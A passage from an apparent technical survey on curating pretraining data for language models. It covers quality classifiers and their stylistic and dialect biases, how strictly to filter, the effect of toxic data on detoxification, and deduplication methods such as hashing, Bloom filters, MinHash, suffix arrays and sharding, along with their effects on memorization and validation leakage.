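Many builders assume that a classifier finds pages resembling the positive examples, and that a model improves because it trains on more such text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (earlier titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*). They used several sets of positive examples to select smaller and smaller shares of RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They then trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection, always with enough text to avoid repetition.

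Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for most sets of positive examples, as selection became stricter, the models first got better at predicting those examples and then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest selection produced a model that predicted the positive examples worse than a model trained on unselected text did.

The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. If it trains on equal numbers of positive examples and crawled pages, the ideal score for a page $x$ is

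$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities say how common such a page is among the positive examples and in the crawl. Suppose that science explainers make up 2% of the positive examples and 0.1% of the crawl, while news reports make up 10% and 5%. The explainers score 2/2.1, or 0.95, and the news reports 10/15, or 0.67. A strict threshold would therefore keep the explainers and drop the news, even though news is five times as common among the positive examples. The classifier selects pages that are unlike the rest of the crawl, and these resemble only some of the positive examples.

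To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of positive examples into ten groups by score. As selection became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest-scoring group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. When the researchers instead chose training data to resemble the whole set of positive examples, the model predicted that set better but did worse on ARC-Easy.

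They also argue that selected text can be better than an unlimited supply of positive examples. They selected the top 20% of the crawl, used that text as new positive examples, and then selected the top 1%. Training on the 1% gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the 20%. But this experiment largely compares a strict selection with a loose one, and their earlier results already favoured strict selection.

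Their last test starts from a definition of quality. They call a clean dataset "better conditioned" than a dirty one if training on the clean text gives a lower prediction error even on the dirty text:

$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\theta_{\text{dirty}}$ are the models trained on each dataset. When Nait Saada and colleagues made text dirty by scrambling the words in some documents, training on cleaner text mostly did help with the dirtier text. They found no such pattern in text ranked by the quality classifier, and conclude that these classifiers mainly bring training text closer to the benchmarks. Requiring cleaner text to help with dirtier text is a demanding definition of quality, though, since a model trained on science explainers may well predict gossip columns badly, and few developers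 would consider that a problem.

### Educational content or Wikipedia style

A classifier trained to predict educational ratings might still respond mostly to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC.

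| Classifier | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, labels from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, labels from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 |

The average score rose for all three classifiers, and with FineWeb-Edu's it rose in all 26 subject areas. Between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to at least 3, the usual threshold for keeping a page. The garden shop's advice to feed ferns lemonade would probably score higher if it were reworded as "Ferns benefit from weekly applications of lemonade", but it would still be wrong. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use the same method to plant false or harmful text in training data.

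Some of the higher scores may be deserved, because a rewrite can remove clutter and put facts in a sensible order, which makes a page easier to learn from. Su and colleagues improved their models by rewriting low-quality pages in this style.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents using the instructions that Penedo and colleagues had given to Llama 3. The students' ratings were 0.77 points lower on average than those of a newer Llama model, so training on language models' ratings may be part of why the classifiers score documents too high. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

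### Whose writing counts as good

Any set of positive examples for a quality classifier reflects somebody's taste. WebText, for example, depends on what Reddit users linked to and upvoted. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) cites quality filters as a case where developers' unstated values enter a model. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that classifiers may remove good text written in dialect, colloquial language or the speech of particular social groups.

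Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb with models trained on FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the text that passes an educational filter. The models trained on filtered text were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. The filtered text also contained more about education, history and politics, and less about business, entertainment and travel. C4's blocklist had also removed much African American English, but readers can see which words a blocklist bans. A classifier's criteria are spread over thousands or millions of learned numbers, so builders have to look for them with tests like these.

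Using several scores could reduce the influence of any one idea of quality. For CuraWeb, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to give each page nine scores, including writing, knowledge, reasoning and educational value. The scores for writing and educational value had a correlation of only 0.17, so combining them into a single score would obscure the difference between well-written and educational pages. They selected pages using both the scores and a measure of diversity. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on CuraWeb scored 1.8% higher on average than those trained on competing corpora, but CuraWeb's different rules and deduplication method may account for some of the gain.

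### How far benchmarks share the classifier's taste

Defenders of classifiers can point to large benchmark gains in many experiments by different teams. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain these gains. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed text that matched MMLU questions from DCLM and trained again, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7.

Benchmarks and quality classifiers often favour the same kind of text. MMLU and ARC contain school and exam questions, FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects school-level teaching material, and DCLM's selects text that resembles answers to questions. Of the positive examples that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, ARC-Easy's own questions raised the ARC-Easy score most. Their maps of the selected text also show that it becomes more like common benchmarks as selection becomes stricter.

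Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and on a looser version that keeps pages scoring 2 or more. Their results show that the choice of tests can matter a great deal.

| Test | Looser version | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 75.4 | 70.7 |
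| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 53.2 | 53.2 |

The stricter filter raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others, leaving the average unchanged. Some of the losses may come from repetition, since FineWeb-Edu has a much smaller amount of distinct text. Penedo and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off and chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag.

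This criticism applies less easily to DCLM's classifier, because in the same comparison, models trained on its text outscored those trained on both versions of FineWeb-Edu on seven of the ten tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA. Selection therefore probably does more than prepare models for particular benchmarks. It is difficult to say how much more, because most benchmarks consist of short English questions with known answers and rarely measure how well a model understands slang, tells a story or gives advice about everyday life.

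### How strict a filter should be

Li, Fang and colleagues got their best results from the top 10% of pages, but they never ran out of good text because their training runs were short and their pool of pages was large. The best share of pages to keep changes with longer runs. Su and colleagues estimate that DCLM has about 1 trillion tokens after near-duplicates are removed, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. Training on that many tokens from DCLM alone would mean repeating essentially the same text many times, with less and less benefit.

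Su and colleagues therefore kept all five tiers of Nemotron-CC, which has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens, and controlled how often each was used in training. They also stopped applying the usual filtering rules to pages with high classifier scores, because those rules and a perplexity filter had removed 18% of the high-quality tokens. A model trained on the full corpus for 1 trillion tokens scored about the same on MMLU as one trained on DCLM (53.0 against 53.4). An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3, compared with 65.3 for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

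Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of many sizes on the sample and on each filtered version until performance stopped improving or their computing budget ran out. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text performed worse than those trained on most of the filtered versions, however long the training lasted. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions.

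The researchers measured prediction error on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written texts, and found the same pattern on each. Unfiltered training thus gave lower error even on FineWeb-Edu, whose pages a quality classifier had chosen. Adding documents with their words in random order hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones, probably because the scrambled documents still showed which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle bad text separately, while in a small model bad text interferes with the rest.

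The experiment puts strict filters at a disadvantage, because a filter that keeps 2.1% of the sample leaves only 14 million tokens, which the models had to repeat hundreds of times. With larger samples, unfiltered text also takes more training to outperform filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed one pass through the 670-million-token sample to overtake one trained on text from the RefinedWeb filter, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens.

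From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool would beat their RefinedWeb version at around $10^{30}$ operations of computing. The usual approximation for the cost of training is

$$C \approx 6NM$$

for $M$ parameters and $N$ tokens. Four passes through the pool are 960 trillion tokens, so a budget of $10^{30}$ operations would pay for a model with about 170 trillion parameters. It is also some 2,000 times the $5\times10^{26}$ operations that the researchers give for the largest training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limit, which for now includes every developer. Their pool also ends before 2023, so it has little of the machine-written text that fills newer crawls.

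Adding convincing but false text to a corpus does not help a model. A model trained on many pages that say Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that claim. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages about questions from four MMLU subjects and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. Quality classifiers offer little protection against the contradicting pages because they score a page's style and topic, not its accuracy.

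### Toxic text and later detoxification

Developers usually train a model further after pre-training to make it polite and helpful, which weakens the case for removing toxic text beforehand. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models whose training data contained from 0% to 20% toxic text. Before any detoxification, models trained on a larger share of toxic text wrote more of it. But a model trained with 10% toxic text responded better to detoxification, both through prompt instructions and through steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. With weak steering, it became less toxic than models that had trained on clean text or received other treatments, and its general ability to predict text declined least.

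The proposed reason is that a model that has read more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it after pre-training without disturbing much else. This fits with what Longpre and colleagues found, that models trained on heavily filtered text are worse at recognising toxicity. If a developer releases the model without that later suppression, the toxic text only makes its output worse.

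## How duplicate text is found

Filters and classifiers evaluate each page separately, so if one copy of a page passes, every identical copy passes too. Deduplication removes these copies, but it is harder because it requires comparing pages with one another. Methods range from tests that need little computation and catch only identical text to ones that need much more and can detect the same content in different words.

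### Why the web repeats itself

News agencies sell the same article to many newspapers, and each publishes it with small changes. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found two news items that were identical except that one opened with a place name and the other with the initials of the Associated Press. Shops and travel sites fill in templates, so one page in C4 advertises flights from Halifax to Basel and another advertises flights from Maui to Dubrovnik in almost the same words. Licences, copyright notices and spam also recur across thousands of sites.

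*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl often revisits pages that have not changed, so a corpus built from many snapshots can contain the same page dozens of times.

Comparing every page with every other page would find all these copies, but $N$ documents form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. C4's 365 million documents form about $6.7\times10^{16}$ pairs, which would take a computer about 2,100 years to check at a million pairs per second. Practical methods therefore avoid most of the comparisons, usually by reducing each text to a short code and comparing only texts whose codes match.

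### Hashes of documents, addresses and lines

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost never do, so sorting the numbers brings exact duplicates together. Changing a single character produces an unrelated number, so this method would not match the two flight pages.

Hashing can remove a large share of a corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that had 38.7 billion pages from 104 snapshots left after filtering. Removing exact duplicates within each snapshot eliminated 24% of the pages. Comparing pages across all the snapshots raised the total removed to about two-thirds, leaving 12.7 billion.

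A builder can also hash each page's URL, which takes even less computation. This misses an article that appears on two sites, and it treats an updated page as a copy of the old version. Penedo and colleagues tried it on 20 trillion tokens of FineWeb text from which they had already removed near-duplicates within each snapshot. Keeping one page per URL removed 71.5% of those tokens.

Hashing single lines catches menus and notices repeated on otherwise different pages. It can also damage good pages. If thousands of recipes contain the line "Serves four", only one keeps it. Penedo and colleagues removed 77.8% of tokens by keeping only one copy of each line. In another version, they looked for repeated spans of three lines and treated every number as 0, so that text differing only in a price or date would match.

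### Bloom filters

A program that reads pages one after another has to store the hashes it has already seen. For a billion pages with 128-bit hashes, the hashes alone take up 16 GB. A Bloom filter needs much less memory but sometimes flags a new page as a duplicate.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each pick one position for a page, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. If any of a new page's bits is still 0, the program cannot have seen the page before. If all of them are already 1, it treats the page as a duplicate.

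Suppose a filter has ten bits and uses two hash functions. Page A sets bits 2 and 7 to 1, and page B sets bits 4 and 9. The hash functions then pick bits 4 and 7 for page C. Both are already 1, so the program discards page C even though it is new. The program cannot mistake a repeated page for a new one, because the first copy already set the same bits to 1.

Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *LSHBloom*, give the number of bits $m$ that a filter needs for $n$ items and a false-positive rate $p$:

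$$m = -\frac{n \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

A Bloom filter for a billion pages with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 needs 24 billion bits, or 3 GB. It would wrongly discard at most about 10,000 pages, which hardly matters in a corpus of this size. But the builder has to choose the filter's size in advance, and the error rate climbs if the corpus grows larger than planned.

Bloom filters can also detect partial overlap. DCLM used one to record every short run of words in the corpus. DCLM removed a paragraph if too many of its runs had appeared earlier in the corpus, and applied the same test to whole documents.

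### MinHash: measuring overlap

MinHash finds near-duplicates, and most large corpora now use it. It treats a page as a set of shingles, which are overlapping runs of words or tokens, often five at a time. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles they contain between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The garden shop's sentence "Ferns grow best if you feed them lemonade once a week" has 11 words and therefore seven five-word shingles. Changing "week" to "month" alters only the last one, so the two versions share six of eight distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.75. Changing "feed" to "give" instead alters five shingles, and the similarity falls to 2/12, or 0.17. In a 500-word page, the same change would typically leave a similarity of 0.98. A very small edit can therefore prevent a short text from being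 detected as a duplicate.

To estimate the similarity without comparing the full sets, the program uses a hash function to give every shingle a number and keeps only the smallest number for each page. Each distinct shingle across two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. If both pages contain the shingle with the smallest number, their minimums match; otherwise they differ. The chance of a match is therefore the share of distinct shingles that both pages contain, which is the Jaccard similarity.

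Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a list of minimums, called its signature. The share of positions where two signatures match is an estimate of the pages' similarity.

### MinHash: choosing which pages to compare

Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still too many pairs. The program therefore cuts each signature into $r$ bands of $b$ numbers and hashes each band. Two pages become a possible match if at least one of their bands is identical. (Some papers swap the letters $b$ and $r$.)

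If the pages have similarity $s$, each number matches with probability $s$, so a whole band matches with probability $s^b$. The chance that a band fails to match is $1-s^b$, and the chance that all $r$ bands fail is $(1-s^b)^r$. The probability of at least one match is therefore

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^b)^r$$

Lee and colleagues chose $b=20$ and $r=450$. At a similarity of 0.8, a single band matches 1.15% of the time, but the chance that all 450 fail to match is $(1-0.0115)^{450}$, or about 0.5%. The program therefore catches about 99.5% of such pairs. The table applies the formula to this setting and two others.

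| Similarity | Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | Olmo 3: 26 bands of 11 | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 9% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 41% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 67% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 90% | 92% |
| Numbers stored per page | 9,000 | 286 | 112 |

With more numbers per page, the probability of a match rises more steeply around the chosen similarity. Penedo and colleagues accepted a more gradual rise for FineWeb because 9,000 numbers per page, the count used for RefinedWeb, take a lot of computation and storage. The RefinedWeb paper describes "20 buckets of 450 hashes", but this must be a slip for 450 buckets of 20, because buckets of 450 would miss practically every pair with a similarity of 0.8.

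A builder can correct false matches by checking the candidate pairs more carefully. Lee and colleagues calculated each pair's actual Jaccard similarity and then its edit similarity:

$$\mathrm{EditSim}(x,y) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDistance}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Two pages counted as duplicates only if both similarities were above 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that also compares candidates by edit distance, though its developers accept some false positives for speed. FineWeb's pipeline treats a matching band as sufficient, so about a fifth of pairs with a similarity of only 0.6 count as duplicates. Pairs that share no band are missed, and no later check can recover them.

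Khan and colleagues tested several methods on 50,000 scientific documents with known duplicates. MinHash found roughly 70–90% of the duplicates and made few false matches. Dolma's method, which looks for exact copies of paragraphs, found fewer than 40%. DCLM's Bloom filter found most duplicates but also flagged many unique documents when duplicates were rare. The researchers made the duplicates by cutting documents short or extracting their text with different programs, so the results may not apply to adverts and templates. Li and colleagues, who built DCLM, also found that its Bloom filter and MinHash disagree about which documents are duplicates.

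### How pairs become clusters

Most pipelines then join the matching pairs into clusters and keep one page from each. If pages A and B both match page C, all three go into the same cluster, even if A and B don't match each other.

Long chains of matches can join pages that share no shingles. Suppose that ten pages have 90 shingles each, and that each page copies the one before it but replaces ten more of the first page's shingles with new ones. Neighbouring pages share 80 shingles out of 100, a similarity of 0.8. The first and third pages share 70 out of 110, or 0.64, and the first and last share none. If the program keeps only the first page, it still deletes the last one as a duplicate.

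Olmo 3's developers reduced this risk by checking the similarity of pages within each cluster. They compared every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 pages, and ran MinHash again on larger clusters with a much stricter setting of 200 bands of 31. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) avoids building clusters across bands because common boilerplate can link enormous numbers of pages.

Corpus builders must also decide which copy to keep. FineWeb's pipeline picks one at random, and Olmo 3's keeps the most recently crawled version. Beam's developers rank their sources and keep the copy from the highest-ranked source, but they also consider document quality.

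### Suffix arrays: finding repeated passages

MinHash compares whole pages, so it can miss a long disclaimer shared by two otherwise different articles. A suffix array can be used to find such passages wherever they occur. A suffix is the part of a text from a given point to the end, so the word "banana" has six. The array lists the starting points of all suffixes in alphabetical order, which puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other.

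| Suffix in alphabetical order | Starts at letter | Opening letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

The array is the middle column: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same opening together, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbouring rows. Here "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" starts at both letter 4 and letter 2.

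Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a corpus into one long sequence, built its suffix array, and looked for neighbouring suffixes that began with the same 50 or more tokens. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. They checked 25-token matches by hand and found no false positives, then doubled the minimum length to 50 to be safe.

Deleting a repeated passage can leave a broken sentence, because the match starts and ends wherever the two texts diverge. One passage that occurs 5,358 times in C4 starts with "is a great place to begin your search" and ends with "the perfect agent available to help with your". If an estate agent's page has "Our Denver office" before this passage and "move to Colorado" after it, the deletion leaves "Our Denver office move to Colorado". Lee and colleagues warn that credits are often repeated across documents, so deletion could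 remove an author's name and leave the author's text.

Corpus developers have several ways to limit the damage. RefinedWeb's developers tried cutting out the repeated text, leaving it on the page but not training on it, and dropping pages that contained too much of it. Olmo 3's developers look for repeated sequences of at least 500 bytes. If a stretch of text begins and ends with such sequences, and they cover at least 80% of it, the developers delete the whole stretch, including the fragments in between. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes keeping the first occurrence of each repeated passage and removing the later ones.

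### How much duplication the methods found

Lee and colleagues applied MinHash and suffix arrays separately to four English datasets. These included LM1B, which contains single sentences from news commentary, and RealNews, which contains news articles from Common Crawl.

| Dataset | Documents that are near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
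| English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |

The corpus sizes in the same paper imply slightly different figures for C4, with MinHash removing 3.9% of documents and suffix arrays removing 6.7% of tokens. LM1B has few repeated passages because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. Most of the near-duplicates the researchers saw in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as sports results.

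C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for duplicates. The RealNews filter compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so it missed copies that began with a different place name. Many of the duplicates left in C4 were templated texts that differed only in a name, product or date.

Most of C4's near-duplicate clusters, 1.8 million of them, contained only two documents, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 each, and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word passage about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times. C4's duplicate removal probably missed it because the passage starts mid-sentence and the words before it varied from page to page.

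The two methods overlap considerably. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, 77% also contained at least one repeated 50-token passage.

C4's duplication rates are low partly because it comes from a single snapshot. In Olmo 3's 104 snapshots, hashing removed two-thirds of the pages, and MinHash then removed nearly a quarter of the rest.

### Duplicates in meaning

None of these methods would match an article with a thorough paraphrase or a translation. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, compares documents by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It groups similar documents, compares them within each group, and removes any that are too close to another.

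Comparing documents only within groups keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A billion documents form about $5\times10^{17}$ pairs, but dividing them into 10,000 equal groups leaves only about $5\times10^{13}$ pairs to compare. This method misses duplicates that fall into different groups.

D4 first runs SemDeDup, then groups the remaining documents again and discards the most typical ones in each group to make the corpus more varied. It therefore also removes some documents that are not duplicates.

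Khan and colleagues point out that semantic deduplication takes a lot of compute because it runs a language model on every document. The similarity threshold is also harder to interpret than a count of shared words. Two independent guides to repotting ferns may have very similar embeddings, although each contains advice the other lacks.

### What deduplication costs

For a corpus of C4's size, deduplication takes little computation compared with training. Lee and colleagues' MinHash run on C4 used about 41.5 kWh of electricity, less than 1% of the 5.86 MWh they estimate for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4 for two epochs. Building C4's suffix array took under 12 hours on a 96-core machine. The array takes up 1.5 TB, compared with 350 GB for the text.

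Larger corpora often do not fit on one machine, so builders split them into shards and deduplicate each one separately. Olmo 3 used 32 shards for MinHash and 56 for suffix arrays. If pages are assigned to 32 shards at random, two near-duplicates have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard, so both usually survive. Sharding works much better on large clusters of duplicates. Of 1,000 copies of an advert, at most 32 would survive, one in each shard.

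Li and colleagues measured how many duplicates sharding can miss. They made their own version of RefinedWeb in 16 shards, then ran MinHash on all of it at once, which would have removed another 45% of the documents. When they ran the same test on the official RefinedWeb release, they found nothing more to remove.

RefinedWeb's developers split Common Crawl into 100 parts and, after each part, passed a list of the URLs they had kept on to the next. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes the more thorough solution of deduplicating every pair of shards together. With 32 shards, this takes 496 runs, and the builder must then merge the duplicate groups from all of them.

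### Faster and updatable indexes

MinHash needs an index of all the bands it has seen, and searching this index takes most of the running time. Khan and colleagues' LSHBloom replaces the index with one Bloom filter per band. On 39 million academic papers, this reduced the running time from 37 hours to 3 and the storage from more than 200 GB to 11 GB. LSHBloom found almost the same duplicates as ordinary MinHash.

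Each filter adds its own false positives. If each of $r$ filters has an error rate of $p$, the chance that at least one wrongly reports a match is

$$p_{\text{total}} = 1-(1-p)^r$$

With nine bands and a rate of one in 100,000 per filter, the total is about nine in 100,000.

The savings at larger scales are less certain. Khan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary index would take up 46 TB for 10 billion documents, but elsewhere they estimate 277 TB for only 5 billion. Scaling up their measurement gives about 26 TB for 5 billion.

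When a corpus keeps growing, each new snapshot must be compared with everything already collected. PUFFER, which Yang and colleagues built at the AI company Zyphra, stores the band hashes in sorted files on disk and searches those. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, while LSHBloom reached 600 million in ten hours. An ordinary MinHash index had used more than 900 GiB of memory by the time it reached 174 million documents. The tests started from precomputed band hashes, so the times exclude computing signatures.

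PUFFER also lets a builder withdraw a dataset from the index, for example after a licence dispute. Withdrawing it does not restore pages that the program already rejected as copies of pages in that dataset. To recover them, the builder must reprocess the affected releases.

### Deciding how many copies to keep

Most methods keep one copy of any duplicated text they find. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, argue that the number of copies kept should depend on how often a passage occurs and how long it is. In samples of repeated passages from FineWeb-Edu, they found that passages with many copies were mostly templates, notices and adverts, while those with few copies were more varied and included quotations and reposted ordinary paragraphs.

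Their program splits pages at line breaks and sentence ends, merges pieces shorter than 32 characters with the text that follows, and replaces numbers in ordinary prose with a placeholder. It then hashes each piece and counts its copies across the whole corpus, so it finds duplicates even when they are in different shards. A suffix array can find repeats this method misses, such as those that cover only part of a piece.

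The rule for how many copies to keep comes from an accidental effect of sharding. Suppose that a passage has $C$ copies, spread at random over $N$ shards, and that a program deletes every copy in any shard that contains more than one. A given copy survives if the other $C-1$ all land elsewhere, so the expected number of survivors is

$$g(C) = C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

Rare passages keep most of their copies, while very common ones lose nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues use this curve without any actual shards and treat $N$ as a setting. For a passage of $L$ characters, they then reduce the number towards one as $L$ approaches a limit $L_0$:

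$$T(C,L) = \left\lceil 1+\bigl(g(C)-1\bigr)\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{L}{L_0}\right)\right\rceil$$

The outer brackets mean rounding up. With their settings of $N=100/3$ and $L_0=512$, the formula gives the following numbers of copies to keep.

| Length of passage | 3 copies found | 33 copies found | 300 copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 400 characters | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 600 characters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

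The program deletes surplus pieces only where they form an unbroken run of at least 100 characters, to avoid leaving gaps in sentences. It may therefore keep more copies than the table shows.

Wang and colleagues started with 6.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, whose builders had removed near-duplicates only within each snapshot. Running MinHash on the whole corpus reduced it to 1.01 trillion. The new rule cut this to 905 billion tokens, and a sharded suffix array cut it to 937 billion. Keeping one copy of every piece left the fewest tokens, 800 billion, but did not produce the best model.

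## What deduplication does to trained models

Models trained on deduplicated text copy much less of it word for word. They also usually do somewhat better on other tasks, but at least two teams found that removing too many duplicates made their models worse.

### C4 with and without its duplicates

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters for about two epochs each: one on C4 as published, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 or more tokens. Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data.

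| Training text | Copied tokens after one epoch | Copied tokens after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-duplicates | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, removing near-duplicates had reduced copying by a factor of 10, and removing repeated passages had reduced it by a factor of 14. These are large effects, given that neither method removed more than about 7% of the corpus. After two epochs, the factors had fallen to 6 and 9. The second epoch repeats every page, which may be why copying rose in the two models trained on deduplicated text. But this cannot explain why copying fell in the model trained on the original corpus. With only one training run per version, some of these changes could be chance.

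The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a document and compared their continuations with the real text. When the prompt came from a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the real continuation exactly or almost exactly more than 40% of the time. The other two models still copied these documents more often than unique ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be necessary to eliminate this.

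Released models also reproduced text from their training data. In about 200,000 texts generated by GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, more than 5% of the tokens belonged to 50-token passages from the training data. The figure was 1.38% for 25,000 texts generated by GROVER-Mega, a model trained on the news articles in RealNews.

Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text. All three models had about the same perplexity on C4 validation documents with no near-duplicates. On validation documents with near-duplicates in the original training text, the models trained on deduplicated text had higher perplexity because they had not seen the copies. Removing repeated passages from the training text lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points. Repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point, so this improvement is probably real.

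In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues measured only perplexity and copying, so "better" refers to those two measures. They did not test their models on downstream tasks such as answering questions. They also argue that deduplication makes training cheaper because it shrinks datasets by up to 19%, a figure that comes from RealNews, not C4.

### Leakage between training and validation text

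Researchers keep validation text out of training, but a validation document may still have a near-duplicate in the training text. A low perplexity on that document may only show that the model memorized the copy. Splitting a corpus at random does not prevent this. If a builder holds out one document in 1,000, and a held-out page has a single near-duplicate in the corpus, that copy ends up in the training text 99.9% of the time.

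Lee and colleagues looked for such leakage in four datasets.

| Dataset | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training text |
|---|---|
| RealNews | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.92% |
| C4 | 4.60% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.72% |

C4's often-repeated passage about wedding designs also occurs 61 times in its validation text.

To see how leakage affects published results, the researchers split the validation text of existing models into duplicated and unique examples. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.11 on the duplicated examples and 23.58 on the unique ones. Its perplexity on the full validation set was 21.77, so leakage made the model look about 1.8 points better. The differences were smaller for two GROVER models trained on RealNews. The smaller model had a perplexity of 13.77 on duplicated articles and 15.73 on unique ones, and the larger had 7.68 and 9.45.

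Some of the gap may arise because duplicated text is easier to predict, even for a model that was not trained on it. A template for flight adverts, for example, uses simple and repetitive language. But memorization clearly matters too, because removing the copies from the training data in the C4 experiment raised perplexity on these documents.

Leakage can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. If two models perform equally well on new text but one memorizes more of its training data, that model will score better on a validation set that overlaps with the training set. Lee and colleagues therefore deleted the training copy of any text that occurred in both sets and kept the validation copy.

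### How the number of copies affects memorization

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models write out 100-character sequences from their training text without a prompt. A model that simply sampled from its training data would produce a sequence with ten copies ten times as often as a sequence with one. In the models they tested, it appeared about 1,000 times as often on average. If the rate follows a power law, this means that it grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies $d$:

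$$\frac{\text{rate}(d)}{\text{rate}(1)} \approx d^{3}$$

Doubling the number of copies of a sequence in the training data would make a model produce it about eight times as often. But the models produced training sequences far less often than a program sampling directly from the data would, and they very rarely produced sequences that occurred only once. The steep rise appeared in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on either C4 or OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText. It also appeared with different sequence lengths and ways of choosing each next token. The larger of two otherwise similar models copied more at every level of duplication.

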